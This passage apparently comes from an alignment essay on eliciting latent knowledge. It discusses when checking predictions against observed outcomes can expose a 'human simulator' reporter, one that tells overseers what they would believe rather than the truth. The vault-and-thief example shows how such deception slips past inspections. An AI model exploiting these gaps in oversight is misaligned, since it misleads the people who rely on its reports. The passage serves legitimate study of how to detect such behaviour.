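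This test can catch an error that every model shares, provided that the outcome is observed in the world, not supplied by another model or a person's opinion. A bull charging at a white cape counts against every model that predicted it wouldn't. But the models will pass if people who share the misconception wrote the answer key.

The outcome also has to depend on the concept and arrive in time to be useful. The vault's owner could open it on randomly chosen days and check the reporter's answers against what is inside. That would expose a human simulator if a thief had faked the picture before one of the inspections, but not if the thief had left a replica good enough to fool the owner in person.
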